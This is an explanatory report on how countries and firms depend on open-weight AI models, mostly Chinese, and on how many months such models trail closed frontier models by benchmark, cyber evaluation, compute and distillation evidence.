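# Relying on foreign open-weight models for frontier AI, and why open releases trail the frontier

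## How open-weight models serve as an AI import

The abilities of a large language model lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on servers they control and sell access. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that training a model at the frontier, the highest capability available at a given date, now costs billions of dollars. Only companies in the United States and China do it. Published weights are a kind of import for firms and governments elsewhere, which build their own products on technology developed abroad. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

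### What a download contains

Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives the weights, some configuration and code for running them, and a licence. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who makes and uses open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because a developer can publish weights under any licence and with any amount of information about how it made them.

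The licence sets the terms of use. Apache-2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences, allow modification and commercial use free of charge, and Apache's copyright grant is irrevocable. More than 80 percent of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight) carry fairly permissive licences like these, according to Hugging Face figures in a report by the Chinese news site 钛媒体, *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Some developers write their own terms. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in September 2026 under a "GLM-5.3 License", according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. Alibaba has announced plans to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to the Russian news article *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026).

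Developers usually keep their training data and training code private. Without them, an importer cannot rebuild the model, check what went into it or train its successor. One exception is the American research institute Ai2, which publishes its training data as well (Ai2, 2026). But Lambert and Brand counted only about 15 million downloads of Ai2's models between August 2025 and March 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen family had ten times as many in February 2026 alone.

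Open-weight models also come without updates or support. The model's knowledge stops where its training data does, and any improvements from the developer come only if it chooses to publish new weights. The blogger Leech, writing in late 2025, had seen no Chinese developer offer a service-level agreement (a contract that guarantees uptime) or cover customers against copyright claims, as American companies do.

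### From download to product

Suppose an insurer in a country without a frontier developer wants an assistant that reads claims and drafts replies. Its engineers would probably start on Hugging Face, an American platform with more than three million public models, or on ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform. They have to choose a model size, which determines how much memory they need. The memory in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. With each parameter rounded to four bits, a form of compression called quantisation, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. The largest open model released between January and July 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters and needs about 1.4 terabytes at the same precision, which means at least one server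 full of data-centre chips. The insurer can often download a copy that somebody else has already compressed. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads on its platform to models from individual users and from groups with no clear national base.

The insurer then has to choose where to run the model. It can buy chips and run the model in its own building, which keeps customers' data in-house. Leech thinks this makes sense only at very high volume or for very simple tasks, because the fixed costs are high and most companies lack the skill. The insurer could instead rent chips from a cloud company, or pay a hosting company that already runs the model and bills by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

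The engineers can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a few thousand past claims and good replies, so that it picks up the company's vocabulary and the national language. They can change all the weights or train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. Either way, the result works only with that base model, so the insurer has to fine-tune again when it switches to a better one, although it can reuse the examples.

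At this point the model still only turns text into text. Scaffolding is the software that connects it to the claims database, writes its prompts, checks its drafts against company policy and passes doubtful cases to a person. *Open Source* (2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper on open AI for governments, attributes much of the success of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to this layer of tools, tests and guardrails around the model. Most scaffolding still works after a change of model. Leech observes that an engineer can in principle switch models by editing one line of code. But a careful company then has to repeat its expensive tests, so in practice it tends to keep the model it has.

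To use a closed model, the insurer sends each request to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface) and pays by the token. It gets stronger models, along with the developer's upgrades and support. But the developer sets the price, decides which versions to keep running, and can refuse service to a whole country. In the summer of 2026, an export control briefly barred overseas users from Anthropic's Fable 5 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Such an order can't cut off a copy of Qwen on the insurer's own machines. Customers who use an open-weight model through a hosting company's API have some of the same protection, because another company can serve the same weights if the host closes or raises its prices.

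### Who supplies the weights

The main Chinese suppliers are Alibaba with Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with Kimi, Z.ai with GLM, and MiniMax. Alibaba publishes models of every size, including some small enough to run on a phone, while the other four concentrate on very large models. Lambert and Brand credit DeepSeek with 47 percent of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, the only size class in which Qwen has no clear lead.

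American companies publish weights as well, though rarely at that scale. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese release each month had at least 754 billion. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported these Hugging Face figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The largest American releases in the other two months were Nemotron 3 Ultra from the chipmaker Nvidia, with 561 billion, and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in those seven months were Chinese models that American firms had fine-tuned, compressed or converted to suit particular chips. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are smaller but popular. In May 2026, the larger gpt-oss had six times the downloads of any other model in its size class. Europe's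 main supplier is the French company Mistral, an early leader. By Lambert and Brand's count, the European share of new derivatives (fine-tunes and other adaptations) fell from a peak of 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026, and the Chinese share reached 70 percent.

Downloads follow a similar pattern. By March 2026 Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of the main Chinese language models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Hugging Face, counting more broadly, reported about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. Hugging Face's count excludes downloads from other platforms, which may explain some of the difference.

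All these download figures are a poor guide to how many importers run a near-frontier model. Automated test systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a bank that downloads a large model once and runs it for a year adds only one to the count. 华尔街见闻 also reported from the same Hugging Face data that, among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1 percent.

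Token counts come closer to measuring actual use. OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week that ended on 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, 65 trillion of them by one DeepSeek model. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, the whole platform handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine. These figures are not market shares, because OpenRouter's users are not typical and its count leaves out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms and private servers.

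### National projects on foreign weights

Governments do the same as the insurer. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) draws on an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that lists 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Fifty of them are language models. Forty of those disclose how the model is made, and 23 of the 40 start wholly or partly from somebody else's open weights. Several use more than one base model, which brings the total to 36 uses. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of these, Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6, Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech model Whisper for 3.

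- Ukraine is fine-tuning a national language model from Google's Gemma. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, explained the choice in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper: "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box".
- Poland announced PLLuM in February 2025 and used Mistral's weights as a base. Chavez found no new national project on Mistral's weights in the rest of that year.
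- The United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a reasoning model on a Qwen 2.5 base, in September 2025. Only months earlier the country had announced Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with American partners.

Nearly two thirds of the national projects' disclosed base models come from US firms, while downloads lean toward Chinese models. Timing probably explains part of this difference, since Llama led the download counts until September 2025. Qwen appeared in one national project before 2025 and in four more during that year. Projects built on Llama are also exposed to Meta's release decisions. In 2026 Meta declined to publish the weights of its new Muse Spark model on safety grounds, and Chavez expects many governments to need a different base if Meta keeps withholding weights. Meta did release a new open model that summer, which makes its future releases harder to predict.

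### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on AI policy, thinks the supply of open models is too uncertain to plan around. His *Import Imperatives* (2026) argues that middle powers, countries with real economic or political weight but no frontier developer of their own, must import frontier AI. One way they do so now is by building scaffolding around open models, which he writes "fundamentally assumes the continued deployment of highly capable [open-source] models." He considers that assumption already shaky because open models are usually a generation behind.

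He sees reasons for developers to release open models and reasons not to. The US administration would like American companies to publish good open models and win users back from Chinese ones. But a company that gives away impressive capabilities has trouble meeting its revenue targets, and concerns about misuse remain unresolved. China might keep publishing strong models to undercut American sales, or it might equally stop once other countries depend on them.

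Taken apart, the argument has six premises, some of which Leicht leaves implicit:

1. Middle powers need AI close to the frontier, because their firms compete with rivals who have it and their governments face attackers who have it.
2. A product on open weights needs new and better weights from time to time to stay competitive.
3. Open models trail closed ones by enough to matter.
4. Commercial pressure and fear of misuse discourage American developers from publishing their most capable models.
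5. Chinese releases could stop, whatever purpose they serve today.
6. Nobody has yet settled whether Chinese weights are safe to rely on.

*Against Comparative Advantage* reaches the same conclusion even as it grants optimistic assumptions one at a time. If Chinese companies keep publishing, middle powers still could not use the weights in national security, where frontier capability matters most and trust in China is lowest. If American companies also keep publishing, they would hold back anything that competes with their own paid products, so the lag would remain. The conclusion can therefore hold even if one of the premises about suppliers is false. It depends much more on the first premise, that middle powers need near-frontier AI, because a lag harms only countries that need the capabilities they lack.

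Leicht has no more faith in ordinary API contracts and subscriptions, because the seller can change their terms. He sorts the dangers to importers into three levels, from price rises to a complete cutoff. In February 2026, he wanted governments to negotiate long-term access to American models and called it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers would build frontier models themselves. In a later interview that Reed published, Leicht argued that allied democracies should build frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

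### The case for relying on open models

The Tony Blair Institute disputes the need for frontier models. It argues that most of AI's economic value comes from fitting models into existing work, and that small specialised models can do many of the valuable tasks. It therefore recommends that governments spend on data, tools and skilled people, which it says pays off even if the gap between open and closed models widens.

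Companies have a strong financial reason to use Chinese open models. These cost 60 to 90 percent less to use than American closed models, an OpenRouter employee estimated in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, and the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive says saves millions. On some tasks, the cheaper model is also better. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of single-attempt web page design, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. The Hugging Face report covered in that article puts the leading open models only two to five months behind the frontier on some benchmarks, a delay that hardly matters for an assistant that drafts replies to insurance claims.

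List prices somewhat overstate the savings from cheaper models. Leech pointed out in 2025 that several Chinese models used many more tokens to finish the same task, which reduced the savings. Yicai Global adds that foreign rivals remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks, so the Chinese lead in traffic has not brought matching revenue. This pattern fits the institute's case for routine work, but it does little to address Leicht's concern about cyber defence, where an attacker may have a newer model than the defender.

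Open weights also appeal to importers because a developer cannot recall weights that have already been copied. The importer's capability therefore never falls below that of the best model it holds. But that level stays fixed while everyone else's rises, and users of open models have been quick to switch. By Lambert and Brand's count, Meta's Llama models handled 37 percent of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's monthly top ten in January 2025. By August, newer Chinese models had displaced them from the top ten, although anyone could still download and run them.

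## How far open models trail the closed frontier

The case against relying on open models depends on them trailing closed models by enough to matter. Researchers measure both the lag, which is the time an open model takes to reach a level of capability after a closed model does, and the gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed and best open models on the same date. Lags measured in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tests used and in the rule for calling two models equal.

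### One lag worked out

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model to match that score appears to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. The best closed model before it, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.2. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed by 153 days, or about five months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7 and was 6.1 points ahead.

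Both figures change a good deal within a single week:

| Date in 2026 | Best open model | First closed model at that level | Lag | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 255 days | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 7.8 points |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153 days | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 points |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 156 days | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 points |

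Kimi's release cut the lag by more than three months. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro pushed the gap back to its old size, but the lag grew by only three days. A new closed model never changes the lag on the day it comes out, because the lag is counted from the date when closed models first reached the open model's level. An importer can use the lag to see how old the best open capability is, but nobody can know how long open models will take to match the newest closed model until one does.

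Tiny differences in score can also move the lag by months. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. If it had scored 0.07 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5, the next closed model to match would have been GPT-5 Pro from October, and the lag on 19 April would have been 194 days instead of 255. The scores are nowhere near that precise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

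### Averages over many releases

An average over many dates smooths out these jumps. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and the average gap at about 7 points, roughly the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. It repeated the calculation for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

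"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. Epoch drew many random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each one. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, even if the closed model won all the others. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The calculation for Kimi K2.6 above uses this stricter rule.

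The rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one five months. Other indexes suggested that the gap was narrowing. It looked small that spring on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave the model 54 points on its release day, against 57 each for the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses this index to track 324 open models, 23 of which beat every open model before them. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It fell as low as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro and stood at 3.4 months with GLM-5.2.

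In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a straight line through such points until the lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks from the same company and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

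The gap is hard to measure partly because benchmarks become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once every good model scores near the top of an old benchmark, it no longer distinguishes them.

### Tests that developers cannot train on

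A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training on similar questions, or on the benchmark's own questions if it fails to filter them out of the training data. Epoch cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. It thinks this is probably because open-model developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks, and it warns that its own averages may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models.

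The effect looks large. One way to measure the lag is to divide each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and count the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each step. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several steps on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In the spring of 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, based on about 110 such crossings. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

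Private tests are also biased, and several of their biases make open models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that counts as private. Many benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given level early by luck. The true lag on unfamiliar tasks may therefore be somewhat shorter than 8 to 10 months. But developers of both open and closed models train on tasks that resemble tests, and the big closed companies get more feedback from business customers, so the lag in everyday work could be larger than any benchmark shows.

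Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, and private questions or hidden answers now make up 60 percent of the weight. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the gap between the top closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also gives more weight to practical tasks that a model carries out as an agent, so secrecy explains only part of the change. The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, but Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. The best models that anyone could download that day, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

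### Cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which each attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest suit specialists with more than ten years of security experience. The models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

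The open models did worse on longer attacks. AISI also built simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of them takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

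The two sets of tests together give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had found in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks the results slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the 4-to-7-month estimate does not reflect the progress of two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 produced some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

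The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's finding, since a model can be four months behind the frontier and still be far less capable if the frontier has just advanced sharply.

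By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's separate cyber index. Its score matched the closed frontier's from 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure does not mean that the cyber lag grew over the summer.

### The newest comparison

The most recent figures are Raschka's from 3 December 2026, which use Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to place models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first model to reach that level, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

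The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 points. It matched Claude Fable 5 and trailed the closed frontier by 177 days. An importer that rules out Chinese weights is therefore about six months behind the frontier, and one that accepts them is about three months behind. The lag varied among earlier releases. On the day their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

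Open models look further behind in score than in time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the rebuilt Intelligence Index in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. OpenAI and Google, whose newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family, both rank between them. The gap to the best closed model grew from 12 points in late October to 18 about a month later, while Kimi's score barely moved.

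These totals average over tasks on which the gap varies widely. Open models are close to the frontier in much ordinary coding and office work but far behind it on the hardest scientific problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with 67 percent. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi also beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, slightly more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on FrontierCode 2.0, in which maintainers of real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes to their code. But on the expert-level questions of HLE-Diamond, Kimi scored 37 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.

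All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. Developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, and both Epoch and Raschka point out that a company may have reached a given level of capability before it sold a model that good. The lag behind unreleased models would be longer by an unknown amount.

The gap may also grow. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese developers, who are short of computing power and have more trouble learning from the outputs of closed models, to fall as much as nine months behind. On a broad index, the gap for early December is still about three months.

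### Is that a generation?

Leicht wrote in February 2026 that open models are usually a generation behind. The best open model at the time, Kimi K2.5, had an ECI score of 148.2. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, from August 2025, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By version numbers, Leicht was right, and the gap was arguably slightly larger than one generation. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a generation behind, since it is level with Fable 5.1 while Fable 5.2 is on sale.

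But a generation has no fixed length. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026 and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 was leading the index by early December. Epoch's average gap of 8 points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So "a generation" can mean three months or most of a year. The phrase roughly describes rank, but a government deciding whether to wait for the next open model needs to know the lag in months for its intended task.

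### Where a few months matter

The lag matters little for routine work such as the insurer's claim replies, because the task does not get harder. Open models only have to be good enough to be useful, and for a lot of paid work they now are. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. On a test of office work such as presentations and analysis, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 at 1668 in July, above Claude Opus 4.8 (1600) and below Claude Fable 5 (1760).

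Waiting also makes the same capability cheaper. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on the cyber tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Importers with modest hardware cannot run a model the size of Kimi K3, so they face a longer wait than headline figures such as Kimi's three months. Epoch AI found in August 2025, in a study listed on its *Open-weight models* page, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. An insurer that runs Qwen on a single card should plan for a lag of up to a year.

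The lag matters more where capability is rising fast. On Epoch's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. A company that relies on an open model for such a skill could be selling a product that barely works while its competitor's works well. The lag also matters more for long tasks without supervision. A programmer who checks every change can get good results from an older model, but a firm that wants an agent to work alone for a day needs the model that makes the fewest mistakes, and AISI's simulated attacks suggest that open models fall further behind as tasks get longer.

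The effect of the lag is clearest in security, where the importer has an opponent. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A government that relies only on open weights gets none of that time, because it receives the new capability on the same day as any attacker who downloads the model. It also receives it 4 to 7 months after any attacker who has found a way to use a closed model.

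## Why open-model developers are slower to reach new capabilities

Open models lag behind closed ones by the time their developers need to match a capability that a closed model already has, plus any time they then keep the finished weights private. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag on publication included both delays, since Artificial Analysis had tested the model before Moonshot released the weights. Developers choose how long to withhold their weights, but how quickly they can match a capability depends on their computing power, research and training data.

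Closed developers also hold back finished models, sometimes for months. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days to release Fable. With a wait that long, an open model released three months after the closed model it matches arrives almost seven months after the closed model's training ended.

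### A tenfold shortage of compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute (computing power for training and running models) as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the compute can compensate by using it more efficiently.

The chip shortage affects developers long before the final training run. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, such as checking whether a method that works on a small model still works on a large one. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A developer with fewer chips has to try fewer ideas, train smaller models and serve fewer users.

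An older Epoch AI dataset, which ends in January 2025, covers the ten models with the most training compute at each date. In China that compute grew 2.9-fold a year from late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. By the end of the data, the Chinese trend was about two years behind. Yet DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was little more than four months behind OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek had evidently found ways to use its chips more efficiently.

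A poorer developer can invent better methods, copy other people's, or train on the outputs of stronger models. Each of these shortens the lag only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If a new method halves everybody's costs, a developer with a tenth of a rival's budget can still afford only a tenth as much training.

### Inventing and copying methods

DeepSeek has invented methods that save a lot of compute. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the record a model keeps of the text so far. Group relative policy optimisation trains a model by comparing several of its own answers to the same question, so the developer no longer needs a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. Epoch AI cites both as evidence of good research taste. It also sees an advantage in having little compute, because developers can take more risks when a failed training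 run is small and wastes less.

On balance, though, Epoch expects the richer companies to invent faster. They can afford more experiments, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, improve efficiency more as training runs get larger. They also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, about half as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

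Copying a capability takes fewer resources than developing it first because the copier already knows that it can be done. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, when only the outlines of AlphaFold 2's design were public. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, but the academic team used about half as much compute. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of o1's release.

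Even a developer that fully understood a new closed model on launch day would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the closed developer would use that time to move further ahead. Closed developers can also copy open ones. Researchers move between richer and poorer companies in both directions, and publishing a model's weights makes its developer's methods easier for everyone to study, including companies with ten times the compute. Epoch therefore doubts that copying can offset much of the compute shortage.

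### What distillation saves

Distillation favours the poorer developer more clearly. A strong model, the teacher, answers a large number of questions, and the developer trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The company that built the teacher has already paid for the research and training. It can distil its own models into smaller ones, but at the frontier it has no stronger teacher.

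DeepSeek provided a public test when it distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, which is very little by the standards of language-model training. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
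|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is far smaller. That student kept 97 percent of R1's score on MATH and 87 percent of its score on GPQA. The smallest student did well on MATH but scored only 34 percent on GPQA, where random guessing gets 25 percent.

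Epoch estimates that a model trained without distillation would need several times more pre-training compute to match distilled models on GPQA, and at least a hundred times more on MATH. This difference suggests that distillation can transfer a narrow skill with much less compute than broad ability. Evidence on broad ability is more limited. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. People who compared GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56 percent of the time, although the mini model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

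Suppose, to use an invented number, that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of four. A developer with a tenfold shortage of compute is then still 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times short. If frontier training compute grows 4.8-fold a year, the rate Epoch measured up to January 2025, the developer has the equivalent of what the frontier had about seven months earlier. Without distillation, it would be about 18 months behind. If closed companies cut the saving from a factor of four to a factor of two, the developer would be five times short, or about a year behind. Improvements in method that reach every developer would shorten all these lags, so comparing them is more useful than the figures themselves.

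DeepSeek's test also makes distillation look easier than it is for a company copying a closed rival. DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers, while closed developers hide their models' reasoning. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the benchmarks than on them. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks, which means attempting tasks and learning from its successes and failures. A company that distills still has to build the practice tasks and find the chips for this training.

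### Why the gap opens and closes

The gap between open and closed models has widened and narrowed in cycles, even though open-model developers have been constantly short of compute. According to Cloutier and colleagues, a closed developer finds a new way of training, builds a model with it and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, partly by distilling the new model, and the gap closes until somebody finds the next method. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, test the models of each era on benchmarks from that era, and set the best score in each to 100.

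| Era | Early closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

At the start of the first era, Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, far below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. In the second era, the original DeepSeek-R1 was only 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek needed a second version of R1 to close that gap, and by then OpenAI and Google had moved on to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authors conclude that open models catch up in half the time in each new era.

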